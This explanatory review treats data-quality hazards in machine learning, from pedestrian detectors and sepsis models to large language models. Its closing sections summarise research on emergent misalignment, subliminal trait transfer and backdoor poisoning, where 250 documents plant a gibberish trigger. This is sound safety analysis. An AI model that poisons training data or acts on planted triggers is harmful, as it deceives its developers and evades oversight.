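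Results varied a lot between datasets with the same kind of error. Filling in missing values helped in 86% of comparisons on US census data but only 6% on Airbnb listings. Li and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm seldom mattered. One of the few exceptions was k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the most similar known cases. Removing outliers helped it more often than it helped the other algorithms.

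This seems to contradict Budach and colleagues, who found that the algorithm often mattered. The results may differ because Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings, whereas Budach and colleagues mostly left them at their defaults. Another possible reason is that the CleanML results record only the direction of a change, so a small loss and a severe one both count as "harmed".

### Large random errors and small patterned ones

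Random errors in training data may have no noticeable effect on a model, even when there are many of them. Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, used records of 12,330 visits to an online shop to train 14 algorithms to predict who would buy something. Maurino corrupted up to 80% of the training examples and kept the test data clean. Each of 728 scenarios combined one algorithm, one type of error and one or more corrupted columns. Only 44 scenarios (6%) showed a statistically clear change in score that averaged more than 5% of the original.

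One algorithm, trained by stochastic gradient descent, accounted for 34 of the 44 cases of sensitivity. Each algorithm had 52 scenarios, so this one was sensitive in about two thirds of its scenarios, while the other 13 were sensitive in only 1.5% of theirs. Maurino used default settings throughout, and tuning might have made this algorithm less sensitive.

Errors in columns such as the month of the visit sometimes mattered even though those columns were not among the most useful for prediction. Using a model's ranking of features to decide which to examine, as Ryan Conmy and colleagues did in the diabetes study, could therefore miss errors that matter.

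*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAVAGE, software that searches for the most harmful pattern of data errors. It tries a rule, such as "delete the wage of anyone without insurance", retrains the model, measures the damage and uses the result to choose the next rule. Patterns that affected only about 5% of the data severely reduced performance, far more than random errors did.

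SAVAGE looks for the worst case, so its results don't show how often such damage occurs. But missing values often follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 columns with gaps in 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns, software could use the other columns to predict which values were missing, with an F1 above 0.9. Some of these gaps may be intentional, since a census has no reason to record a small child's wages. Even so, experiments that delete values at random, like those of Budach and colleagues, probably understate the harm that real gaps can do.

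SAVAGE can also remove whole records, for example to simulate a computer error in one ward that leaves some women out of a medical dataset. This is the closest of these experiments to "less coverage", the deviation behind the missing night images.

### When two defects interact

A worksheet normally has one deviation per line. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, this is safe when defects are independent, because their effects on measured accuracy add up and developers can repair each one separately. If defects are associated, repairing one changes the effect of another. In the audit, models retrained on corrected labels gained at least 1.9 percentage points on a separate set of documents used to study distribution shift. Wrong labels had therefore caused some of the loss that looked like distribution shift.

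A shortage of examples and random label errors can make each other worse. In the simple account described earlier, a model gives a new image the most common label among similar training images. The table shows the chance that most of those similar images have the wrong label when there are two classes.

| Similar training images | All labels correct | Each label has a 20% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
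| 11 | 0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 10.4% |

In this account, the shortage alone does no harm and the label errors alone do little, but together they cause the model to err about one time in ten, so a team that tested each defect separately could dismiss both.

One defect can also reduce the harm from another. In Budach and colleagues' experiments, missing values in the data a model was used on generally did less harm if its training data had missing values too. Suppose the four hospitals filled in every missing blood count in their training records but their laboratories remained slow. Live records from the wards would then have gaps that the training records did not, and the repair could make the model's early scores worse. The action column should therefore cover the live data as well.

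Li and colleagues found cases where combining cleaning steps helped and cases where it hurt, though in very few datasets. Cleaning missing values and outliers together worked better on credit records than cleaning either alone. Removing duplicates and correcting inconsistent names gave worse results on film and restaurant records than correcting the names alone.

Researchers can also introduce a second defect by accident. For example, deleting examples of cyclists to test the effect of class imbalance also shrinks the dataset. Budach and colleagues avoided this by keeping the total size constant when they changed class proportions. *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* (2026) describes a stricter design for models that predict which code contains bugs. After each change to one defect, the researchers measure whether the other has also changed.

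No team could test every combination of defects, because the 44 deviations in the road-image matrix form 946 pairs, and each defect can occur in different amounts. It makes sense to start with defects that affect the same examples, such as a shortage of night images and poor labels on those images.

### A 60% error rate can almost disappear in an average

Most of these results are averages over a whole test set. If group g makes up a share w_g of the test set and has an error rate e_g, the overall error rate is:

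E = Σ w_g e_g

Suppose 2% of the people in the test images use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 60% of them but 5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.1%. If it missed 5% of wheelchair users too, the overall rate would be 5%, so their higher miss rate raises the overall rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

A test on 1,000 people might not reveal the difference, since chance can move an error rate of 5% by about 1.4 points either way. The difference would also fall below a cut-off like Maurino's, because a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93.9% is only about 1.2% of the original score. Averaging F1 over the classes would not reveal it either if the wheelchair users are labelled "pedestrian".

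Average accuracy also counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm equally. Two detectors with the same score could pose quite different dangers if one mostly misses people and the other mostly makes the car brake for shadows.

Harmouch describes Fault Lines, a benchmark with 15 datasets and 22 models that adds label errors mainly to particular groups. With fewer than 10% of labels wrong in this way, differences in how models treated the groups grew by up to 700%, while overall performance sometimes looked stable. The 700% is a relative increase, which could mean a gap that grew from one percentage point to eight, so you can't tell from it how large the final gaps were.

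Fairness measures are closer to what a safety team needs, but a detector can treat all groups equally and still be very dangerous if it misses 60% of the pedestrians in each one. For the road images, the team should measure the share of pedestrians missed in each group and condition relevant to a hazard, and compare it with the limit in the safety requirements.

Mistakes that the training and test labels share can still hide a model's failure. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well when up to 25% of labels were wrong in this way.

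### Which effects can a team rely on?

The table sorts the main pairs by how strongly these experiments, and the earlier ones on labels and ageing data, support a prediction. "Dependable" refers only to the direction of the effect, because its size varied in every case.

| Evidence | Pair | What a team can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly dependable | Other than + label value, in the test set | A misleading score, usually too low if the mistakes are random |
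| Fairly dependable | No + input value, in use but not in training | Worse predictions |
| Fairly dependable | Other than + label value, with the same mistake on most similar examples | The model repeats the mistake |
| Fairly dependable | As well as + number of examples, for exact copies within a large training set | Little change |
| Depends on context | No + input value, in training | Little change or a large loss, depending on the pattern and the dataset |
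| Depends on context | Other than + input value, in training | Little change up to a threshold that differs between datasets |
| Depends on context | Other than + label value, at random | Little change if errors are few and similar examples are plentiful |
| Depends on context | More or less + class proportions | Little change in F1 unless extreme, but possibly distorted probabilities |
| Depends on context | Before + age | Depends on what has changed since |
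| Hardly tested | Less + coverage, for a named group or condition | Unknown without an experiment |
| Hardly tested | Other than + unit; late + label time | Plausible harm, with little controlled evidence |
| Hardly tested | Most combinations of defects | Possibly more or less than the sum of the separate effects |

The experiments provide little evidence about "less coverage", although it is one of the most natural deviations for a HAZOP team to write down. Budach and colleagues did not include it among their six dimensions, and the CleanML tools could not repair it because cleaning does not add images that were never taken.

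A team with 4,000 night images can still use them to estimate whether more would help. It could train the detector on none of them, then 1,000, 2,000 and all 4,000, adding daytime images to keep the total constant, and measure the share of pedestrians missed at night each time. If the share is still falling steeply at 4,000, the shortage probably matters and more night drives should help. If it has levelled off, more images of the same kind may add little, though images from unlit roads still could. The test set would also need night images from those roads.

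## Can a hazard be traced back to a defect in the data?

Researchers who add a defect to clean data know the cause and measure the errors that follow. An accident investigator has to work backward from the error to its cause. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian on an unlit road, and its records show that the detector missed the person. The team's worksheet has a line for missing night images, but that doesn't prove that the missing images caused the error.

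To read the worksheet backwards with confidence, the investigator would need a clean mapping between defects and consequences. Three conditions would have to hold:

1. Each kind of defect has one kind of consequence.
2. Each kind of consequence has one kind of cause.
3. The link survives retraining, so a model trained again on the same data makes the same error.

The same type of defect can have different consequences. Deleting values from training tables, for example, can have almost no effect or cause a large loss, depending on the dataset and on which values are missing.

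A consequence can also have more than one possible cause. The detector could have missed the pedestrian because of wrong labels, a fault in the car's image processing or a badly chosen detection threshold. Even much more specific symptoms can have several causes, as when two models built in the same way give one patient very different risks of dying. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes how chance in the labels can produce such conflicts. If similar patients have a 40% risk of dying, whether a particular record ends in "died" or "survived" is partly luck. Different outcomes would have produced a different model, so two models can conflict even when every label is correct. The same conflict can arise when the labels stay fixed and only the random seed changes. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

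### Underspecification: one dataset, many models

The link may not hold after retraining, mainly because of the effect of the seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Such models can behave very differently in use.

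In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images, the models' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's ordinary score poorly predicted its score on the altered images, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped much in finding one that handled altered images well.

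The same thing happened with medical models. The performance of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models got worse by different amounts. Some had relied much more than others on when and how staff ordered tests.

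A simple epidemic model, also from D'Amour and colleagues, shows how this can happen with perfect data. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on a disease at first, and D the number of days for which that person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2 a day. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, it is 0.4 − 0.2, which is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but under the standard equations 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 15% in the second. Which version the forecaster gets depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

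The data therefore cannot be the whole cause of a bad forecast, because the same data could have led to a good one, but it is part of the cause, because later case counts would have ruled out the wrong version. The missed pedestrian could be similar. Suppose everyone in the 4,000 night images is standing under a streetlight. One seed might produce a detector that relies on body shape, and another might produce one that relies on the bright patch of pavement. Both would pass a test with similar images, but only the second would fail on an unlit road. The lack of unlit pedestrians in the data would make that failure possible, and the seed would determine whether it happened.

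D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and use. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were such a good clue in the training data that any model optimized for test score would use them, so retraining with a new seed should produce much the same defect.

### Which errors come back after retraining?

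An investigator can retrain the model with several seeds and check whether the error returns. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers for medical images in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of cases on which a group's models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for a set of blood-cell images to 50% for a set of breast ultrasounds. On some other cases, every model in the group was wrong.

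An error that all the models share is a better reason to examine the data than one that only some of them make. It doesn't prove that the data is defective, because the image may be unclear or the network design unsuitable. Lockfisch and colleagues also use "equally valid" loosely, for any model that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best in its group. Accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points in one group of ultrasound models, so some of those models may have been worse than others.

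Some simpler models pass the retraining test. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained risk models 100 times each on simulated patients. When the data stayed fixed, logistic regression with a non-random fitting method gave identical predictions every time. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, the predictions of a neural network trained on 500 records typically spanned 14 percentage points. The span grew to 49 points when the training records changed too. In this example, the data mattered much more than the random seed, although Miller and Blume describe their effects as comparable.

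For language models, the stability of the link between training data and behaviour seems to depend on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. Models also agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

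### Tracing a prediction to training examples

If an error keeps returning, the next step is to look for the training examples that caused it. Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on a particular output. The most direct way to measure that effect is to retrain the model without the example and compare the outputs. If the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present rises from 30% to 35% after retraining without a certain image, that image had lowered its confidence by five percentage points. Repeating this for 100,000 images at an hour per run would take more than 11 years. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining as the gold standard for checking attribution, but says that even thousands of such runs require too much computation.

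Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Give each training example i a weight w_i, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Let f(w) be the model's output after training with those weights, and f(1) the output when every weight is 1. Then:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1)

The influence of example i, ∂f/∂w_i, is how fast the output changes as that example's weight changes. Removing the example takes w_i from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the output is −∂f/∂w_i.

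Suppose a simple model predicts the same waiting time for every blood test, and training sets that time to the average of four recorded waits of 20, 40, 40 and 100 minutes. The model predicts 50 minutes. For this model, an example's influence is its distance from the average divided by the number of examples. The 100-minute wait has an influence of (100 − 50)/4, or 12.5, so the estimated prediction without it is 37.5 minutes. Retraining on the other three waits gives 33.3. The estimated change is in the right direction but a quarter too small. With 100 records, it would be only 1% too small.

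The 100-minute wait has the most influence, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because a patient may really have waited that long. An investigator can use attribution to decide which examples to check first, but someone still has to compare them with the original records or the labelling rules. Attribution also scores only examples that are in the training data. If the detector failed because that data lacked images of unlit pedestrians, the investigator has to notice that they are missing.

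### How well do the estimates agree with retraining?

In a neural network, an example's influence depends on every later step of training, so most methods only approximate it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it exactly by working backwards through the training steps. They also hold the seed fixed. Without that, the expected error of an estimate f̂ has two parts:

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

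A better method can reduce the first part. The variance comes from random choices in training, and Ilyas and Engstrom call it "fundamentally unattributable to data".

To test the method, they repeatedly retrained the model, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training examples, and compared the results with the method's predictions. The correlation between the two was 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may be due to the test, because the earlier methods aim to predict the average of many training runs and this test used one fixed set of random choices. Removing a random 1% is also a mild change, and a systematic defect, such as the same wrong label on every seated pedestrian, could alter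 the model too much for the formula to remain accurate.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the seed interferes with such tests. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and calculate how well the attribution scores predict the ranking of the results. Let λ be the variance in output due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If researchers average R training runs for each subset, the measured correlation is approximately:

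measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so changing the seed affected a typical output more than choosing a different random subset did. Even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For QNLI, a language task, λ was 0.19, and a perfect method would score about 0.92 with one run per subset. Vary and colleagues estimate the seed's effect and correct for it, which reduces the compute the tests need. Data could still matter a lot on CIFAR-10, because their figures come from random subsets of one dataset, which resemble each other far more than a sound dataset resembles a badly biased one.

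Adding up individual scores can also miss joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which a model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing any single group changes nothing, but removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. Similarly, if 500 seated pedestrians lack labels, labelling one of them may have almost no effect, even though the 500 missing labels together cause the error.

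### Data problems that take years to appear

Attribution starts from the finished dataset, but a defect may have originated much earlier. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses such as health care, farming and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a data problem causes compounding harm later on. Of the participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more.

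| Source of the cascade | Participants affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Developers predict poaching sites from records that omit most attacks |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Busy patrollers leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
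| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Partners change a data format, and a robotics team loses four months of data |

Some cascades took two to three years to appear. Developers had no good measures of data quality, so they relied on the accuracy of the whole system, which could reveal a problem but not its source. Written records sometimes helped more. One team working at sea saved a large part of its dataset because its field notes included the time of a lunch break.

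The 92% figure measures how many developers reported such problems, not how often bad data causes AI to fail. The interviews concentrated on data quality, many participants were recruited through personal and professional contacts, and nobody retrained the models to check the explanations. The examples are still useful to a HAZOP team. The team might correctly record "less + number of GPS readings", but adding readings to one dataset would not stop the patrollers from making the same mistake again.

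### Nineteen possible causes of one sepsis hazard

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) worked back from a hazard to its causes in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their model recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good outcomes, chiefly patient survival.

Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant analysed the treatment process with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for flows of information. Using the guideword "incorrect", they identified a hazard, a sudden change between two consecutive vasopressor doses, which can cause a stroke or heart attack. They listed 19 possible causes of such a change.

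| Where the cause lies | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 6 | A kink in the line |
| The doctor's decision | 3 | The doctor accepts a sharp change that the model recommends |
| Design and training of the model | 5 | The inputs do not describe the patient well enough |
| Patient data that the model receives | 5 | Someone enters a value in the wrong unit |

Unsuitable training data was only one of the 19 causes. The team turned the five design and training causes into requirements, including one that the training patients meet recognised criteria for sepsis. The first version of the model was supposed to satisfy all five. But in a test on the records of 2,160 patients, it recommended at least one sudden large change for 35% of them. Their doctors had made such changes for 3%.

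Jia and colleagues then added the change from the previous dose as an input to the model and penalized large jumps during training. The share fell to 8%. They judged this close enough to the doctors' practice, although it is still nearly three times the doctors' rate and the requirement set no numerical limit. They made both changes together and reported one set of results for each version, so it isn't clear how much each change helped or how much the figures depend on the random seed.

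The cause seems to have been mostly outside the data. Sudden changes were rare in the records, so the model did not simply copy them, and the remedy used the same patients. A shortage of data may have contributed, because records with few sudden changes contain little evidence of the harm they do, but the team did not test this. The missing input is harder to classify. A HAZOP team could record "no + dose history" as a data deviation, while Jia and colleagues treated the omission as a weakness in the model's design. The previous doses were already in the records, so collecting data from more patients would not have fixed the problem.

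### Does a HAZOP need to know the cause?

Defenders of HAZOP can accept all this and still recommend the method. A HAZOP has never required each deviation to have a single cause or an exact probability. An engineer who lists a blocked strainer as a cause of "no flow" knows that a failed pump would have the same effect. The listed causes only have to be plausible enough for the team to consider a safeguard.

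The sepsis study supports this defence. The guidewords helped the team identify a specific danger to measure, and the list of causes gave them ideas for changing the model and adding safeguards around it. For example, an alarm on the pump can reveal a kinked line, and having doctors choose a dose before they see the model's recommendation lets researchers check whether the model is influencing them too much. The team could do this without knowing which of the 19 causes was most likely.

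A plausible cause is enough to justify a safeguard that takes little effort or works whatever the cause. Counting night images takes little effort, so it is worthwhile even if a shortage of them turns out to be harmless. A program that prompts a doctor to confirm any large change in dose would help whether the change came from poor training data, a wrong unit or an unlucky random seed.

They are not enough to support a claim in a safety argument that a repair has removed a hazard, or that a known defect is safe to leave. In the sepsis study, the first model addressed every design and training cause on the list but still recommended sudden changes for a third of the patients, which was discovered only by measuring its behaviour.

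To make such a claim about the night images, a team should train several detectors with them and several without. Suppose five detectors trained without the images miss 8%, 11%, 9%, 14% and 8% of pedestrians after dark, and five trained with them miss 9%, 6%, 7%, 5% and 8%. The average falls from 10% to 7%, which is fairly good evidence that the images help. A team that trained only the first detector in each group would have seen the miss rate rise from 8% to 9% and might have concluded that the images made detection worse.

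The average is still not enough to approve a particular car. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a stress test's result applies to the model tested, not to every model the same process could produce. If the limit is 8%, the detector that misses 9% fails, even though it had the extra images and its group's average is within the limit. The team therefore has to test the detector that will go into the car, and repeat the test after any retraining.

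## Can data pass every check and still make a language model harmful?

A pedestrian detector has one job, so a team can say roughly what its data should contain. The developers of a large language model cannot list in advance everything people will ask it to do, from answering questions to writing code. The model can also learn harmful behaviour from data in which a reviewer would find little or nothing wrong.

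Developers train these models on four main kinds of data.

| Data | One example | What a team can check | What is hard to define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | A page used in pretraining | Source, date, duplicates | What the whole collection should represent |
| Example answers | A request and an answer to imitate | Whether the facts are right or the code runs | Which of many acceptable answers is best |
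| Preference judgements | A rater's choice between two answers | Whether raters agree | Whether the preferred answer is really better |
| Model-written text | An answer that another model wrote | Which model wrote it, if anyone kept a record | What else the new model learns from it |

### What the usual properties can mean

The standards define completeness, representativeness and label correctness relative to an intended use. The interpretations below are inferences about what these terms still mean when the use is open-ended.

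**Completeness** in the sense of coverage requires a defined operating domain, and nobody can define one for every possible conversation. A team can still define coverage for a specific use, such as the programming languages a company supports, or for a specific hazard. The fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic accidentally left out was a gap in hazard coverage, and it was easy to describe because someone had already decided that the data should be included.

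**Representativeness** depends on what the data should resemble. A sample of web text can match the web closely and still differ from what users ask. A close match may also be undesirable, since an assistant should not be as abusive as an online forum.

**Label correctness** can mean several things. An example answer may be factually right and follow the request, yet show behaviour that the developers would not want elsewhere. A preference judgement may correctly record what a rater liked but be a poor guide to accuracy, because the rater liked an answer that was confident and wrong.

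Writing down the desired behaviour helps, but it doesn't prevent all harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attempts to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, because many abilities have both good and bad uses and harm depends on context.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the three datasets in the original experiment. In the first, users asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without warning them. The second had secure answers to the same requests. The third had the same insecure answers as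 the first, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class.

Models trained on the first dataset praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. How often they gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Neither of the other two datasets caused it. Betley and colleagues suggested that an insecure answer to a teacher's request does not have to imply bad intentions.

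The relevant guideword pair is "other than + label value", which here means an insecure answer in place of a secure one. It identifies the defect if a security expert reviews the code, but not if the only check is that the code runs. Even with expert review, it doesn't identify the hazard, because a team would reasonably write "the model produces insecure code" in the consequence column, and nothing in the pair leads from there to praise for Nazis. The third dataset is also difficult because its answers are identical and only the stated purpose differs, which none of the usual parameters covers.

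Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using wrong advice on health, law, car repair and other subjects. They generated 6,000 requests in each field and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Subtle errors, which reviewers are more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than obvious ones. When they mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on fewer than 200 correct code samples almost eliminated the misalignment.

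That repair now looks less complete, because Dubiński and colleagues found that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in place for prompts that resemble the training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt told it to put its answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In a similar test, a model trained on ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes answered normally when the user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

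Stating a purpose also gives only partial protection. Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on the teaching version of the insecure code. GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf tested, the teaching version gave no protection. Between 4.5% and 8.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for plain insecure code.

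### Does the model adopt a bad character?

Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to represent many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious character. They found a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf blocked a set of persona-related patterns throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random patterns made no difference. But blocking the persona-related patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared only because the model had no bad behaviour to generalise.

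Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to act evil produced no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. An automated judge scored the answers for harm, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.6).

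The two explanations may be compatible, since a model could learn a bad character that appears mainly in familiar settings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that misalignment varied across questions and was partly predictable from the model before fine-tuning. Either way, a team should include test prompts that imitate the subject and format of the training data, because general questions can miss the problem.

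### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data has no visible fault, unlike insecure code. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

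Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version goes as follows. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

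dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This cannot be negative, whatever the input is about. The argument does not determine how strong the trait will be in the student. It also depends on the assumption that the trait is in the teacher's weights, whereas the love of owls came from an instruction.

Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano told to love a certain animal, paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects. Software checked that each paraphrase kept its meaning. Students' preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles than that of students with a neutral teacher. The effect was small for wolves and elephants, and not statistically clear for owls. The effect for dolphins was nearly as strong when the sentences insulted dolphins. No one systematically checked the paraphrases by hand, so slight differences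 in meaning may have survived.

The main objection is that subliminal learning may depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when every weight was trained. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with a starting rate of 8.9%. This makes subliminal learning look fragile, at least in open models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation covers the GPT-4.1 nano results.

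The effect may be fragile, but it also occurs with data other than numbers. Egan and colleagues produced it on seven new tasks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The evidence for transfer between different base models is mixed.

Reviewers applying "as well as + label value" can't find the hidden trait by inspecting the data, because they see only acceptable numbers or faithful paraphrases. Applying "other than + origin" can reveal it if the record of origin includes which model wrote the data and what instructions that model had. Recording only that the data is synthetic would not be enough.

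A team that knows which model produced its data can test that model directly, but the team has to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss the effect. To look for an unknown trait, Egan and colleagues fine-tune the same base model on several datasets from one teacher. They then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same each time, because a trait should stay constant across datasets while skills vary. Exaggerating this shared change makes the model mention the trait in unrelated conversations. The method always returns a direction of weight change, even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result.

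### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Poisoning differs from the earlier cases because someone adds the bad data deliberately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added a fixed number of documents designed to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger. In every size of model, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

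This undermines the usual practice of limiting suspicious text to a percentage of the data. A limit of 0.01%, for example, would allow more than 60 times as much poisoned text as the attack needed for the largest model in the experiment. Random inspection would not help much either. If 250 bad documents were hidden among 100 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including at least one.

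The closest pair, "as well as + number of examples", leads a team to the right question, which is what else might be in the data. But asking it does not locate the documents, and a team that records the answer as a percentage will probably dismiss it. The experiment also has limits, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, further training on clean text weakened a similar attack, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

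### Toxic text that helps and dangerous text that is better left out

Bad pretraining data can sometimes make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic language while it writes. The table gives automated toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

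| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preference judgements | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

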